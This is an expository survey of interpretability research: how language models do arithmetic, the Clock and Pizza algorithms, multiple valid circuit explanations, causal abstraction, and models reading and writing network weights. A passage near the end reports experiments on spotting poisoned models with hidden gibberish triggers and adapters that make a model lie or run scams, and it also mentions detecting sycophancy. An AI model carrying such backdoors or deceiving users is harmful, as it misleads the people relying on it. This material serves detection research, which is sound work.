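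*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that three Llama 3 models use many of the same neurons for problems written in symbols, in words and in Python code. Sometimes a model solved a problem in words or code but failed when the same problem was written in symbols. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run corrected more than 97% of these failures in addition and subtraction. However, the successful run had already produced the right answer, and the copied activity may simply have contained it, which weakens the evidence for a shared method.

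The classification also suggests that the rules are less distinct than they appear in a list. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B received exactly the same labels in all three formats, although the labels overlapped considerably. A neuron can fit several rules at once, and a small change in its activity can move it across the threshold for one of them.

### Long sums and uncertain carries

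Column addition starts at the right, but a language model writes the leftmost digit first. It therefore has to account for carries from the columns on the right before it has written their digits. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how the model Qwen3-4B handles these carries when it adds three ten-digit numbers.

For example, in the smaller sum 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5. The remaining digits form 23 + 92 + 36, which is 151, or 1.51 hundreds. A person carries 1 and writes 6 as the first digit. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the 1.51 as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down to 1.

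The method works well when the true value is 1.51, because a small error in the estimate doesn't change the carry. If the true value is 0.99, an error of 0.02 can change the carry from 0 to 1, which makes the digit one too high. The model's mistakes are often off by one and are most common when the true value is close to a whole number, as this account predicts.

A short method with imprecise intermediate values can produce scattered wrong answers, so such answers don't by themselves show that a model has no general method. This answers part of the argument from unreliability. Wen and colleagues describe the imprecision as random noise, but a forward pass gives the same result every time, so the "noise" stands for whatever the short description of the method leaves out. That description can predict which sums the model is likely to get wrong, but not every mistake.

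### Whether a bag of heuristics is an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues' rules can be written as a procedure:

```
for each rule:
    if the rule applies to the problem:
        add its weights to the answers' scores
output the answer with the highest score
```

If the conditions and weights are fixed, every step is definite and the procedure stops, so it is an algorithm in the broad sense, no matter how many rules it has or how strange they look. A procedure that gets some sums wrong is still an algorithm for the function it computes, though not a correct algorithm for addition. The title *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* is reasonable only if "algorithm" means a single robust method of the kind taught in school.

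Whether it is also an algorithm in the narrow sense depends on the rules, because the loop above is short and the rules contain most of the content. Three thousand unrelated rules would need a long description, but a single sentence might be enough if one principle generated them all.

A collection of 15 rules that looks like a bag of heuristics can together identify every number from 0 to 104. Three of the rules each favour the numbers that leave a particular remainder when divided by 3. Five do the same for division by 5, and seven for division by 7. No single rule comes close to identifying a number, but exactly one number in that range has any given combination of remainders.

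They can also add. To find 18 + 4, add the remainders separately:

| | Divided by 3 | Divided by 5 | Divided by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 18 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Remainder of 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Remainder of the total | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The only number below 105 with the remainders 1, 2 and 1 is 22. The method "add the remainders, then find the number that fits" describes all 15 rules, works for any total below 105, and is short enough to teach. It is also an algorithm in the narrow sense. Someone who examined the rules one at a time might see no connection between them. Similarly, the small network's Clock method would look like a collection of weak preferences to someone who examined one neuron at a time.

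Finding many heuristics in a model therefore does not show that it has no algorithm. That conclusion also requires that the heuristics share no principle, and there is good evidence that many of the heuristics Llama 3.1 8B uses for addition do share one. The periods differ from those in this example and the model works with angles, but the method is similar.

This doesn't establish that all the rules have a short description. About 45% of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found important for one operation were not important for the others, so a principle that covers addition may leave much of multiplication and division unexplained. Many neurons also follow their rules imperfectly. For example, a neuron might respond to most problems whose first number is even, but not to 226 − 68. A description that included all such exceptions could be very long.

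*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation can coexist in the same model, and that its methods cannot rule out exact computation. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that there is still no unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic.

Outside arithmetic, there is often less reason to expect one principle to explain a model's answers. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain below the ribs. Features for these symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and the model suggested asking about disturbed vision. In some other medical cases, it seemed to use many heuristics in parallel, some of which made more medical sense than others. People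 could read each connection separately, but like Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons, the symptoms of different diseases don't follow from one principle.

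## Whether a network contains one algorithm or many

Calling a trained network an algorithm that humans cannot read suggests that each network contains a single algorithm. That could still be true if two networks did the same task by different methods, since each could have its own algorithm. It would be harder to defend if many different algorithms fitted the same network and there were no reason to prefer one of them.

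### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Some networks learned the Clock method, which adds two angles. Others, with nearly the same design, learned a method that nobody had described before, which the researchers named the Pizza.

Like the Clock, the Pizza starts by placing every number on a circle. It then finds the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one straight line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The region around each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

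On a clock with seven hours, four pairs of numbers have the answer 1:

| Numbers | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre | Twice the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4/7 of a turn | 1.00 | 8/7, the same place as 1/7 |
| 0 and 1 | 1/14 of a turn | 0.90 | 1/7 |
| 3 and 5 | 4/7 of a turn | 0.62 | 8/7, the same place as 1/7 |
| 2 and 6 | 1/14 of a turn | 0.22 | 1/7 |

The directions 4/7 and 1/14 of a turn are exactly half a turn apart, so all four midpoints are on one line through the centre. Doubling either direction gives 1/7 of a turn, the position of the number 1.

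A network can double a direction without multiplying anything. If the midpoint is at angle t and distance r from the centre, its coordinates are r cos t and r sin t, and

$$|r\cos t| - |r\sin t| \approx r\cos 2t$$

The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives roughly r sin 2t. Absolute values are easy for a network, because |z| = relu(z) + relu(−z). The last step compares the doubled direction with each candidate answer c, which gives the score

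$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cdot\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where w is the frequency of the circle. The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it is the Pizza's weakness. When two numbers are almost opposite each other, like 2 and 6 above, the midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices are thin and a small error leads to a wrong answer.

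### Telling a Pizza from a Clock

Both methods can reach perfect accuracy, so Zhong and colleagues had to look at more than the answers. One of their tests uses the extra factor, which makes the score of the correct answer in a Pizza depend on how far apart the two inputs are. They divided how much this score varies among pairs with the same gap by how much it varies among all pairs. The ratio is near 0 if the gap explains all the variation. It was 0.17 in their example of a Pizza network and 0.85 in their Clock network.

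The other test measures how a small change to the vector for one of the input numbers affects a score. The Pizza uses only the average of the two vectors, so a change to either has the same effect. The Clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The two effects were 99% similar in the Pizza network and 33% similar in the Clock network.

The networks learned different methods because their attention differed. An attention head can multiply one input by another, as the Clock requires, but the researchers had fixed the Pizza network's heads to give every position equal weight. They also trained networks with settings between fixed and normal attention. As the setting approached normal attention, the method changed quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks changed at settings closer to normal.

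The Pizza network also ran several copies of its method at once, on circles that arranged the numbers differently. It got 32.8% of the sums right with only one circle left and 91.4% with three. Two numbers opposite each other on one circle can be close together on another, so the copies correct each other's errors. Networks with intermediate settings may run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

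A single text, such as "Run the Pizza on every circle and add up the scores," can still describe all the copies at once. But we can't infer a network's method from its task. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned to add arranged the numbers in circles, and about a tenth of the deeper networks did. Some of the rest placed the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues did not determine how those networks add.

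### 45,702 explanations of one network

A harder problem arises when several descriptions fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability lead to a unique explanation. They call this uniqueness identifiability, a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and modelling assumptions allow only one set of parameter values.

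The networks were so small that a computer could check every candidate explanation. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It had learned to compute whether exactly one input is on, the same task as in the two-input example.

Some researchers start from the network by looking for a circuit that can do the task alone, and then ask what its neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that gave perfect answers with the rest of the network removed. They then labelled each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", and kept the labellings that agreed with the neurons' activations. They kept about 536 labellings per circuit on average, for a total of 45,543.

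Other researchers start from an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its variables. Many algorithms can do this task. One checks that at least one of the two inputs is on and that they are not both on. Another checks whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 such formulas, tested two of them on this network, and found that both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

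Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when researchers started from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from an algorithm. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. These figures may be too low, because the search left out the largest circuits. In a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

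Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline stopped being significant after four gates. Additional tasks presumably leave less of the network unused. Language models perform far more than four tasks, but they are also far larger, so it is hard to say whether they would have more or fewer explanations.

Some of the 45,702 explanations are compatible with one another. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network with duplicate parts contains that algorithm twice. A circuit that can do the task alone is sufficient for it, but the intact network may also use other parts. Neither point explains why two different formulas both got a perfect score.

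### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Both formulas passed a test from the theory of causal abstraction. In this theory, a network implements an algorithm if someone can match the algorithm's variables with parts of the network so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. Producing the same outputs on ordinary inputs isn't enough.

The counting network from the two-input example is small enough to test by hand. Take an algorithm with two variables: p is true if at least one input is on, and q is true if both are. Its output is "p and not q". Match p with h1 and q with h2, counting any value above zero as true, and count the network's output y as true if it is above 0.5. Researchers then use activation patching on h1 or h2 and check whether the network's answer is the one the algorithm predicts, a test they call an interchange intervention.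 Six combinations can occur:

| h1, h2 | y = h1 − 2·h2 | Network's answer | p, q | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | false | false, false | false |
| 1, 0 | 1 | true | true, false | true |
| 2, 1 | 0 | false | true, true | false |
| 2, 0 | 2 | true | true, false | true |
| 0, 1 | −2 | false | false, true | false |
| 1, 1 | −1 | false | true, true | false |

The last three combinations never occur in an ordinary run. The answers agree in all six cases, so the network implements this algorithm.

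The network does not implement the algorithm that checks whether the first input is on without the second. The values of h1 and h2 are the same when only the first input is on as when only the second is, so nothing in the hidden layer could match a variable for that check. The test can therefore reject an algorithm that gives the right answers.

In networks that nobody designed by hand, an algorithm's variables rarely match individual neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that takes two pairs of objects and determines whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. Earlier experiments had found no groups of neurons that matched the two intermediate results. Researchers found these results after rotating the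 coordinates of a layer's activity, so that each new coordinate was a weighted sum of the neurons' activities.

### When every algorithm fits

A rotation is a simple kind of mapping, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires mappings to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed any reversible mapping between a layer's activity and a new set of coordinates. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task, provided that:

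- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
- every layer has, for each possible answer, some state that leads to it;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The counting network doesn't meet the condition about information, since its hidden layer doesn't record which input was on. Sutter and colleagues argue that large networks come close to meeting it. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets it if its arithmetic is exact.

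The proof works because the mapping can perform the algorithm's computations. If a layer's activity still determines the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input, calculate the variable that the algorithm needs, and output it as one of the new coordinates. When a researcher changes that coordinate, the mapping converts the change into a state of the layer that leads to the required answer. The network needs to do little more than preserve the input and be able to produce each answer.

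Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The researchers tested four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With a complicated mapping, the algorithm matched all four perfectly even when their weights were still random and they could not do the task. The proof does not cover such models, because it assumes that the network gives the right answers. The untrained models had learned nothing, so the algorithm must have come from the mapping.

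### Rocks, programs and brains

Geiger and colleagues connect this result with an older argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that any physical system implements any computation on a simple view of implementation, which requires only that someone can map the system's successive states onto the computation's.

If implementing an algorithm only means passing through states that can be labelled to match its steps, a rock warming in the sun can implement Euclid's method. Applied to 544 and 119, the method finds the remainders 68, 51, 17 and 0. Anyone can measure the rock's temperature at four moments and label the readings "68", "51", "17" and "0", so that the rock has passed through the right states in the right order. Under this definition, saying that a brain or a network carries out a particular computation tells us nothing.

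In "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996), David Chalmers argued that a physical system must do more to implement a computation. A computation's state usually has several parts, like x and y in Euclid's method. Each part needs its own counterpart in the system, and the counterparts must affect one another as the computation prescribes. By this standard, the rock doesn't implement Euclid's method, because no part of it stands for y and so there is nothing one could have changed to get different remainders.

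Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise, but Sutter and colleagues showed that the requirement is still too easy to meet if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Geiger and colleagues call this result an even stronger triviality argument. In one respect it is weaker than Putnam's and Searle's, because the proof assumes that the network already computes the right function. It therefore raises doubts only about how the network computes that function, and doesn't imply that a rock can do arithmetic.

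Geiger and colleagues accept that such a network implements all these algorithms, because someone who has the mapping can control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every true statement of this kind is a good explanation. Suppose a device for the task with two pairs stores only the result for the first pair and the final answer. Comparing those two gives the result for the second pair, so under a suitable mapping the device implements the algorithm that compares each pair separately. But to imitate a change in the first result alone, a researcher would also have to rewrite the rule that produces the final answer. Few people would say that the device solves the task by comparing each pair separately.

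### Which matches to rule out

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network contains one explanation of its own behaviour, and that researchers should try to extract it. They call an explanation faithful only if it matches the network's activity at every layer as well as its outputs, which excludes many accounts that only give the right answers. But an explanation with three variables can match thousands of activations only through some mapping, so researchers still have to decide which mappings to allow.

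The most common restriction is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. This assumes that networks store information in a linear form, which is a reasonable guess because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activity before it and can easily use information in that form. With linear mappings, as one would hope, the match in the largest Pythia model improved during training roughly as the model learned the task.

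The assumption can fail, though. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that repeat sequences of symbols and record a symbol's position in the size of a vector instead of its direction. They knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that was stored non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues add that even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these mappings may also have done part of the task. Simple mappings do not guarantee a single explanation either, since Méloux and colleagues counted multiple labelled circuits even though every gate corresponded to just one neuron.

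Another remedy is to test a match on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on different names, the match with the random model disappeared. The match with the trained model was still perfect for the complicated mapping and fairly good for a linear one. This is the best evidence that a match can reflect something the network has learned. The test assumes that the network processes new inputs in the same way as old ones, and it requires new inputs to try. The logic-gate networks have only four inputs, apart from small random variations, so the test is of little use for them.

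The circuit that researchers find can also depend on the inputs they start with. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing those inputs with equivalent ones can lead to a substantially different circuit, and some explanations look faithful only on the data that researchers used to find them.

A preference for short descriptions would also exclude many matches, especially if the length of the mapping counts. In a random model, the mapping has to compute who gave the mango, so the mapping itself contains the algorithm that seems to be in the network. Geiger and colleagues think that brevity is a useful guide because networks tend to learn compact solutions. Weight decay pushed the network that added modulo 113 towards a compact solution, but not every kind of training does this. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and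 they ask why anyone should reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more neuron.

Researchers may not need to choose a single explanation of a network if several explanations predict its behaviour and help people control it. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

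### Algorithms ordered by detail

Even programs that people wrote normally have several descriptions. Seiller proves that any program that implements a detailed algorithm also implements the less detailed versions of that algorithm, as with the two versions of Euclid's method. Algorithms therefore form an ordering by detail, but a program doesn't implement every alternative. For example, a mergesort program that sorts the left half of the list first does not implement the version that sorts the right half first.

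The counting network can also be described at several levels of detail. The least detailed description is "report whether exactly one input is on". "At least one, and not both" adds two intermediate steps. "Count the inputs and cancel a pair" is more detailed still, because a reader can use it to predict that removing h2 while both inputs are on will make the output 2, not just "true". The weights are the most detailed description. All four are correct, and nobody has to decide which is the network's real algorithm.

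A network has only one lowest-level description, its weights together with the steps of the forward pass, and nobody disputes what it contains. People hope to read a shorter description, and there can be many of these. Those that match the network exactly can't contradict one another about what it will do, since each leaves out different details of the same computation, but they can differ greatly in how much they reveal. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. A short description can also reveal little if it matches the network only through a complicated mapping, because the mapping then performs most of the computation.

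It is less clear how many useful descriptions a language model has. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. This could be harmless duplication, like the copies of the Pizza. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) supports that reading, reporting structurally different circuits that perform identical functions in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the circuits it examined were not interchangeable.

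Whether a network contains one algorithm or many may depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes tests on language models from three families. Researchers took the group of neurons that an explanation would normally name and tried every subset of it. Alternative groups were common when a model had low confidence in its answer, and less common when its confidence was high.

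## Whether the difficulty lies in the reader, the encoding or the computation

Someone who wants to understand a network needs only one correct description of it, though it can have several. People may fail to find one because they are slow at arithmetic and cannot keep thousands of numbers in mind. They may also fail because training has left the calculation in an awkward form, as in the rescaled two-input network, where whole numbers would make the same method clear. Or the calculation may be too intricate for any choice of numbers to make it clear.

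Researchers can partly separate these explanations by giving the same weights to a different reader, or by expressing the same computation in different weights.

### Language models as readers and writers

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave the weights of small networks to GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026. In one test, Astra received a network's 17,253 weights as plain text and had to name the game the network had learned to play. It had no tools, so it could not run code or the network. Astra correctly answered Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. It also identified three other games correctly.

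Takehi and colleagues use the term weight-space programming for work in which a language model reads, repairs or writes another network's weights. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, quotes Takehi's suggestion that models may treat raw weights "like readable, editable code". If that is right, models can read weights that people cannot.

Astra could also write networks. Given the rules and source code of Breakout, it wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the game, in a single reply and again without tools. The network scored 517 points, compared with 25 for a network of the same design that the researchers had trained for 500 million steps. This comparison overstates Astra's advantage, because a well-tuned version of the same training method can score far more than 25. In two other games, Astra's networks scored less than the trained ones.

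Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the main experiments in three days. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, they report that Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three runs. To check whether Astra was recalling a network from its training data, they asked it for networks that could play Breakout with left and right swapped, or with the board upside down. Astra's network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on these versions, but the networks it wrote for them averaged 515.

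### A network that turns back into code

The original Breakout network has 20,486 weights, of which only 815 are nonzero, and it uses only six of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of the six track which way the ball is moving. The other four compute where the ball will land after it bounces off the walls, and the second layer moves the paddle to that spot. The network ignores the bricks because no connection carries information about them.

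The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000. Suppose a unit's output levels off at 0 and 1. A weight of 1,000 turns a difference of 0.01 in the input into 10, which pushes the output almost all the way to 0 or 1, so the unit works like an `if` statement. In a network trained on the game, a typical weight is about 0.08, which would turn the same difference into 0.0008 and hardly change the output.

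Goworek and colleagues gave this network to Astra and to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. Both models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Astra finished in about four minutes and Opus in about six. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tried. In another test, the models received no information about the game. Their programs still reproduced the network's outputs, and both models worked out that the inputs form a ten-by-ten grid.

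They also decompiled three weaker networks that other language models had written, including one that scored a single point. The decompiled programs matched the networks in every state tested, including their mistakes. If the models had only guessed a sensible way to play Breakout, their programs would have played better than the networks, so the models must have used the weights.

The Breakout network therefore carries out an algorithm in the narrow sense, and a reader can recover it from the weights. But Astra had designed the method before it wrote any weights. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) calls turning a hand-designed algorithm into working weights a genuine capability, but does not accept it as evidence that Astra understands weights produced by training. Language models had written all the networks that Goworek and colleagues decompiled.

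Astra did much worse at a task with no obvious program. Goworek and colleagues asked it for a network that recognises handwritten digits. It had to answer in one reply, without tools or access to the images. Astra's networks tested for strokes, loops and patches of ink, and got 50% of the test images right on average. A simple method that compares each image with the average image of each digit got 82% right. A network of the same size got 97% after training on 60,000 images.

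The gap between 50% and 82% is partly because the simple method used real images, while Astra had to rely on its general knowledge of digits. But a network of that size can do the job with the right weights, and Astra did not find them. Astra failed to write a network, and Steele's distinction between writing and understanding applies here too, so somebody might still be able to read the trained digit network.

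### What the models could read in trained networks

In the replication, Astra and Opus named the right game in all 12 attempts on trained networks. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, so they must have been using the weights.

A reader may not need many of a network's weights to recognise the game it was trained on. Each network's input is a ten-by-ten grid with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, and the prompt labels these channels. Every weight in the first layer therefore belongs to a known square and a known kind of object. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to measure the size of the weights leaving each input, then plotted the results as a heatmap. The heatmap shows Breakout's paddle as a row along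 the bottom, and the walls of Pac-Man's maze are easy to recognise. These patterns appear because training does not adjust the weights from an input that is always zero, so squares where nothing ever appears keep their small starting weights.

People can therefore get much of the same information from the heatmap. Astra's advantage was that it could do the arithmetic without running code.

Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original study, to see whether Astra could read more than the layout. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to moles that pop up in nine holes and hits them with the action that normally means "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In the second game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it.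 Astra described the layout well but never identified the ship as the source of the shots. In the third, the "up" and "down" actions fire at targets above and below the player, which Astra identified in one run of three.

The positions of objects are visible in the first layer alone. To find out what an action does, a reader has to follow how the later layers combine those positions, and Astra mostly failed to do that.

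Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Ahmed gave Opus 5.5 the weights as text and no tools. One classifier had been trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, four of vehicles and six of animals. Opus correctly found that the weights of the last layer divide the ten outputs into these two groups.

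Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which moved the vehicles to new positions without changing the calculation. Opus found the group at its new positions, but named its members as if they were still in the standard order. It labelled automobiles and trucks as deer and horses, and its interpretations of nine pairs of categories were all wrong. Another network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Opus mistook it for a classifier of animal photographs and labelled the output for trees "frog".

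Opus could therefore calculate accurately with the weights without being able to interpret the results, and it gave a familiar example in place of an interpretation. Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and notes that tracing 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be impossible for any reader.

### Poisoned language models

Goworek and colleagues also asked whether a reader could find a fault in a language model from its weights alone. They trained two models with 190 million weights each and poisoned one so that it wrote gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra could open the weight files but not run code. In a harder version, it had to compare two adapters, which are small sets of changes to a model's weights, and say which was malicious.

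| What Astra had to pick out of two | Correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | 5 |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 5 |
| Adapter that made the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 16 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 | 16 |

(The last row gives the results for two settings of how long Astra reasoned.)

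In the easiest case, Astra noticed that a few very rare tokens had trained vectors in one model but vectors almost unchanged from their starting values in the other. It concluded that these tokens were the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. Astra could often tell that something was unusual about the weights, which is much less than knowing what the network computes. It never identified the keyword or correctly described what a poisoned model or malicious adapter did.

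### Readers with tools

A reader that can run code has a better chance of reading larger networks. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that only three of Takehi and colleagues' reading experiments used raw weights alone, all on networks with at most 172,000 weights. Every experiment on a language model used Python, and some also ran the model.

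Using Python and a method that people had already published, Astra examined three small transformers that predict text letter by letter and identified exactly which attention heads copy earlier text. Maier considers this the strongest part of that experiment because the researchers could check the answer by measurement. Astra failed to tell from the weights which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with the user. Once Astra could see the models' attention patterns, it chose correctly in all three pairs, though random guessing would do this one time in eight.

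The best-known experiment concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. Astra could use Python and could run the model on practice problems a limited number of times. Astra found a direction in the model's activity associated with repetition and removed it from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that reached the length limit fell from 93% to 33%.

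Several people doubted that this required a special ability to read weights. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a model's activity in a chosen direction. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports that a standard optimisation method could make an equally good repair in minutes while changing an eighth as many weights. The repair also depended on understanding one fault, not how Qwen does mathematics. When Astra tried to improve another small model, which rarely repeats itself, the score hardly changed.

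*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested five language models on 42 tasks of this kind, scored from 0 to 1. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, averaged 0.93 for reading weights and 0.86 for writing networks from scratch. The models did badly when they had to tell whether an edit was merely difficult or was impossible because the network had never learned the necessary knowledge. To do this well, a reader has to know what a network does not contain, and finding one useful part is not enough. Three Claude models scored about 0.5 on this task, no better than guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26.

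These results depend on the reader, and the models used as readers are changing quickly. Goworek and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 identified 28 of 29 networks correctly. *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Downes, 2026) describes a walk-through of such tasks in which the newer Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than Opus 5.5. The failures on game mechanics and hidden keywords may therefore not last, but they show that fast arithmetic and a large memory were not enough for the models tested.

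### From readable code to weights

A network's encoding can change while the function it computes stays the same. Marasini and colleagues reorder and rotate the internal coordinates of their test networks, which preserves each network's behavior but prevents a model from cheating by relying on remembered positions of particular weights.

Tracr, the compiler mentioned earlier, makes it possible to start from a readable program and see what it looks like as weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe how it compiles programs in the language RASP. This example, in simplified notation, calculates at each position what share of the letters so far are "x":

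```
is_x  = (token == "x")
prevs = select(every position up to this one)
share = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the text "axbx", `is_x` is 0, 1, 0, 1 and `share` is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr first works out which values each variable can take. It then gives each variable its own entries in the vector at every position. A number such as `share` needs only one entry, while a letter needs one for each letter it could be. Next, Tracr translates each operation into part of a transformer. An MLP layer calculates `is_x`, and an attention head carries out `select` and `aggregate`. Each part reads the entries of the variables it needs and writes its result to the entries reserved for its output. Finally, Tracr arranges the parts in layers so that every variable is calculated before another part needs it.

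Anyone who knows which entries belong to which variable can follow the compiled transformer step by step. Lindner and colleagues also compressed some compiled transformers so that several variables had to share the same entries, which produces superposition in a network whose program is known. A reader who saw only the compressed weights could not assign each entry to a single variable, even though a person had written the program in three lines.

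Tracr shows that transformer weights can be readable, and that a change of encoding can hide a simple method. The evidence that trained weights can implement a short program comes instead from decompiling transformers trained in the ordinary way.

### Training networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the encoding more readable during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained, so each unit had only a few connections for a person to check.

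The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks. In one, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed to a fixed standard, and replaced each removed part's activity with its average. The circuits that remained in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

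The circuit for quotation marks is short enough to describe in full. One unit in an early MLP layer responds to any quotation mark. A second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text. The sign of that value determines which mark the model writes.

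A second circuit estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. This suggests a weakness, because the same two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The researchers correctly predicted that a long list would make the model get the nesting wrong. (The bracket program that Huang and colleagues recovered avoids the problem by comparing the share of brackets with the share of the start marker.) Predicting a failure nobody has yet seen is much better evidence of understanding than only fitting known outputs.

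Sparsity made the models less capable for their size. Making the models larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved the trade-off between capability and readability, but sparse models still needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a language model with 8 billion weights has hundreds of times as many.

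The smaller circuits suggest that the encoding causes some of the difficulty in ordinary networks. However, the experiment does not isolate the encoding, because a sparse model is a different network and may have learned different methods. Reading it does not automatically explain an ordinary model that does the same task. Gao and colleagues trained "bridges" that translate activity between an ordinary model and a sparse one. They used these to carry changes made in the sparse model over to the ordinary one, but described the results as preliminary.

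### A readable network with a hard question

Some questions about a network remain hard even for a good reader with a clean encoding. The network below checks a guest list, where each input is 1 if that guest is coming and 0 otherwise:

```
t1 = relu(1 - a - b - c)     # nobody comes
t2 = relu(c - a - b)         # c comes without a or b
t3 = relu(a - b - c)         # a comes without b or c
t4 = relu(a + b + c - 2)     # all three come
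y  = t1 + t2 + t3 + t4
```

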